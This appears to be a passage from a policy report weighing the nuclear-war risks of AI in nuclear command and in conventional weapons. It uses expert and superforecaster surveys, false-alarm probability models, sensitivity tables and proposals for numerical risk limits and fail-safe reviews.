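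Experts tend to think that limited nuclear use would stay limited. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes workshops held in 2024 on possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six nuclear experts, country specialists and forecasters estimated the chance that each crisis would pass a series of thresholds, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would most likely stop after the opponent had used nuclear weapons in its own region. But a test explosion outside the opponent's territory, which might kill nobody, counted as nuclear use, so the result is weaker evidence about what would happen after an attack on a city or an army.

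A false alarm also might not lead to an enormous war. If a warning system reported five missiles, as the Soviet system did in 1983, a leader might fire only a few in return. Some nuclear states also have far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia.

### What forecasters think

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest survey of expert opinion on the chance of nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over about 21 years, these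 are yearly chances of roughly 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000.

Answers varied widely around both medians. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. Harvard Kennedy School's seminar notice *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (October 2025) repeats both medians from a two-part survey of this kind, so it is not evidence that opinion has stayed the same since 2024.

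The respondents also considered deliberate, inadvertent and accidental detonations before 2030, excluding tests. Williams and colleagues call a launch inadvertent if leaders order it because of a false alarm, and use "accidental" only for a weapon that explodes without an order from leaders.

| Type of detonation before 2030 | Chance, median expert | Chance, median superforecaster | Effect on forecasts of a catastrophe by 2045 |
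|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4 times higher (experts), 6.7 times higher (superforecasters) |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 times higher (both groups) |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | No change at the median |

These categories are the closest the survey comes to separating the two paths. AI in missile warning would mainly affect the chance of an inadvertent detonation, while AI in conventional systems would more often push leaders towards a deliberate one. The match is rough because a conventional crisis can also make leaders believe a false alarm. The two groups disagreed on the comparison that matters most in the model. The experts thought an inadvertent detonation slightly more likely than a deliberate one, but the superforecasters thought a deliberate one five times as likely.

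The answers also give reason to doubt that a false alarm would usually cause the larger war. An expert who first put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, then tripled it after an inadvertent detonation, would still put it at only 15 per cent. Both groups raised their forecasts more after a deliberate detonation than after an inadvertent one.

In the survey question that came closest to isolating the danger from AI, respondents estimated how much a policy labelled "AI risk assessment" would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 2045. The median expert expected a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,000 a year, and the median superforecaster expected 0.04 points, or about 1 in 50,000 a year. If the policy worked only by removing dangers from AI, AI would have to contribute at least that much to the risk.

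If the war killed 10 million people, the survey's minimum, the experts' figure would equal about 2,400 expected deaths a year and the superforecasters' about 190. The experts' figure would exceed the model's 1,000 direct deaths, and the superforecasters' would too if the war killed more than about 50 million people. This somewhat supports the view that nuclear war matters more than direct errors. But the respondents were judging a policy, not measuring the danger that AI adds, so their answers can't show which path to war is more likely.

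Another answer is relevant to the risk from conventional systems. The median respondent in each group would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although many individuals would. Experts who fear that AI will threaten second-strike forces might expect a larger effect.

### Why estimates differ so much

In one scenario about China, Carnegie Endowment participants estimated the likelihood of an attack on an American state, and the highest estimate was about a hundred billion billion times the lowest. If the crisis happened once every second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be 11 seconds under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest.

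When people multiply probabilities, disagreements about each step can produce much larger differences in the total. There were five steps from the initial crisis to an attack on an American state. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance gets a total of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step a 1 per cent chance gets 1 in 10 billion. The tenfold difference at each step makes their totals differ by a factor of 100,000.

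The participants' areas of expertise did not explain their differences, and discussion may not remove such differences either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

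A more mechanical approach is to model how a warning system fails. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, did this for false alarms in the United States and Russia. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace which combinations of failures would lead to a launch. They also treated false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random but at a steady average rate. If serious false alarms occur λ times a year and each has a probability q of causing a launch, the chance of at least one such launch in t years is

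P = 1 − e^(−λqt)

With one serious alarm every ten years (λ) and a 1-in-1,000 chance that leaders respond by firing (q), the yearly risk would be about 1 in 10,000, or about 1 per cent over a century. These numbers are again illustrative. AI would change λ if it altered the number of false alarms, and q if it altered the chance that people believed one.

The model helps separate these two effects, but its historical data can't show how large they would be. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the article assumes that similar systems and procedures had been in use since about 1975, and notes that there is little public information on how often either country's officers held warning conferences. A new machine-learning system would invalidate the assumption that past alarm rates are a guide to future ones.

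Barrett and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the risk, including lowering alert levels part of the time. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, this made a mistaken war less likely in the model, but they had not worked out its effect on the chance of an intentional one. AI that filters out false alarms raises the same problem, since an enemy might be more willing to strike if it expected leaders to doubt a real warning.

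### Which conclusions survive different assumptions?

The next table varies one or two assumptions at a time. Unless a row gives a different value, each path has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a nuclear war, a nuclear war from either path kills a billion people, and conventional errors kill 1,000 people a year. None of these values is an estimate. The columns show expected extra deaths per year, and a negative number means lives saved.

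| Assumption | AI in NC3 | Nuclear war through conventional AI | Direct errors | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths equally likely | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Conventional, slightly |
| NC3 path ten times likelier | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | NC3 |
| Conventional path ten times likelier | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Conventional |
| Conventional path ten times likelier, but its wars kill 10 million on average | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | NC3 |
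| Each path has a 1-in-100-million chance | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | Conventional |
| Conventional AI prevents 1,000 more wrongful deaths a year than it causes | 10,000 | 10,000 | −1,000 | NC3, slightly |
| AI lowers the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by 1 in 100,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Conventional |

A tenfold change in one probability is enough to reverse the ranking, and experts' estimates differ by more than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the middle half of the experts' estimates for an inadvertent detonation ran from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a hundredfold range.

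The conclusion about direct errors is more robust. These errors determine which risk is larger only if the two nuclear paths nearly cancel out or are both extremely unlikely. A government could still have excellent reasons to reduce these errors, since it knows how to prevent many of them and the deaths they cause are real rather than statistical.

If AI makes a mistaken launch less likely, as in the last row, conventional AI is the greater risk unless it also saves more lives than it takes. A ban on AI in missile warning would then do harm, because it would give up a benefit of 10,000 expected lives a year. The superforecasters put the chance of an inadvertent detonation before 2030 at 0.1 per cent, or roughly 1 in 6,000 a year. AI would need to cut that by only about 6 per cent to lower the yearly chance by 1 in 100,000. A 6 per cent increase would do an equal amount of harm, and neither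 change would be detectable in the historical record.

The rows apply only if AI has some effect on nuclear decisions. If a state keeps machine learning out of its warning systems and its advice to leaders, p₁ is close to zero for that state, however dangerous the software would be if installed.

### Do sums like these mislead?

Critics of expected-value calculations can point out that nobody has observed the event in question. The record since 1945 sets only a weak upper limit on its probability. If the yearly chance of a nuclear attack had been constant, 81 years without one would let a statistician rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a chance above about 3.7 per cent, but not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from one in a billion. For wars that AI might cause, the relevant record is only a few years long.

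The result can also depend on the method used to combine the guesses. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a billion-death war at one in a million, and a tenth expert puts it at one in a hundred. The median is one in a million, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. The average is about one in a thousand, or a million expected deaths. One expert's answer makes the average a thousand times the median, and there may be no way to tell whether that expert is badly mistaken or the only one who understands the danger.

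Very small probabilities create a related problem. Carnegie Endowment researchers think some of their participants' tiny estimates probably did not differ meaningfully, since people who write one in 10 billion and people who write one in a million billion both mean that the event is practically impossible. In the model, however, the first answer gives 100,000 times as many expected deaths as the second. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the cost-effectiveness of policies, partly because unlikely wars far worse than their 10-million threshold may account for much of the benefit.

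These objections are good reasons not to rank the two risks by their calculated totals, but avoiding numbers has its own problems. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were favourable. Leaders also act on numerical estimates even when nobody can check them. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia of the consequences. The Russian troops withdrew that November, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right.

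Break-even figures avoid part of the problem because they do not require a precise estimate of the chance of war. Someone who thinks that direct errors are the main danger, and that a nuclear war would kill a billion people, has to believe that AI's yearly chance of causing such a war is below about one in a million. Others can then ask for the evidence. Someone who ranks NC3 as the greater risk has to explain why AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war through nuclear command than through a conventional war, or why a nuclear war caused that way would kill more people.

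A government also doesn't have to spend equally on two risks even if their totals are equal, since the loss from one may be irreversible and progress against the other may be easier to measure.

### Risk limits from civilian nuclear power

Some analysts want to turn numbers like these into rules. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that a promise of human control doesn't guarantee safety, because people can fail along with the software. They propose that states first accept the goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, then set a measurable limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

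Their model is the regulation of American nuclear power stations. Regulators once mainly prescribed safety equipment, such as backup systems for particular accidents. From 1975 they also calculated how likely different chains of failures were. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Under a rule of this kind, the operator must achieve a specified result but can choose the method. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

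This approach would suit nuclear command in some ways, because the same limit could apply to countries with very different equipment and would not become obsolete whenever developers released a new kind of AI. The limit would also be extremely strict. If the superforecasters are right that the present risk of an inadvertent detonation is about 1 in 6,000 a year, the proposed limit is more than 1,000 times lower.

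To check compliance, Saltini and Pan suggest an event tree, which starts with a failure and follows each safeguard that might stop it. In an illustrative case, an AI system invents a convincing missile attack once every ten years. Backup systems, warning officers and leaders each fail to catch the mistake once in 100 times. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly chance of a launch is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

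which is exactly 1 in 10 million. Now suppose that in 1 per cent of the cases in which the backup systems fail, the officers and leaders also fail because everyone relies on the same corrupted data. The risk rises to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. The backup systems would fail only once in 1,000 years on average, so operating records could not show whether this shared weakness existed.

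Civilian regulators have far more evidence, because hundreds of reactors use similar pumps, valves and generators, and engineers record how often they break. Even so, experience alone can't confirm a one-in-a-million benchmark, because the world's reactors have run for only roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That record includes very large releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima, neither of which was under American regulation. To confirm from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk of a launch is below 1 in 10 million a year, a state would have to operate its system for about 30 million years without a launch.

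An inspector therefore could not at present verify a numerical limit for the whole system. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may prove impossible, and that their methods are weak at measuring human and organisational failures. They think trying is still worthwhile because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but a poor reason to let a state declare its system safe because its estimated risk is low enough.

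Tests of separate parts could work without a record of nuclear accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes three kinds:

- Engineers would measure how often a system confidently gives false information, using data like those it would meet in service.
- Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, so that testers could see whether they relied on it too much.
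- Security specialists would attack the system and watch how both the software and its operators responded.

Several Pentagon offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, would write the framework together. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would carry it out. The proposal includes no numerical limit, so officials would still have to decide what result was good enough.

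They could make that decision by comparing the new system with the old one. Suppose testers feed 1,000 false attack reports into exercises, and officers accept ten with the old software and two with the new. The new software would have improved that step, even though nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war. This kind of test would fit Saltini and Pan's broad goal better than their numerical limit. It would have to include faults that affect several safeguards at once, because testing each safeguard separately would miss the shared weakness in the event tree.

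The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that AI may undermine two assumptions behind older safety reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, and that engineers can test them adequately. It calls for periodic independent reviews of how AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought that fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster thought 10 per cent. But the experts gave the policy only a 15 per cent chance of adoption, and the superforecasters 7 per cent.

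A limit on accidental launches would also not cover nuclear wars that begin with conventional AI. Numerical limits would be easier to enforce for conventional targeting, where investigators could count wrongful strikes.
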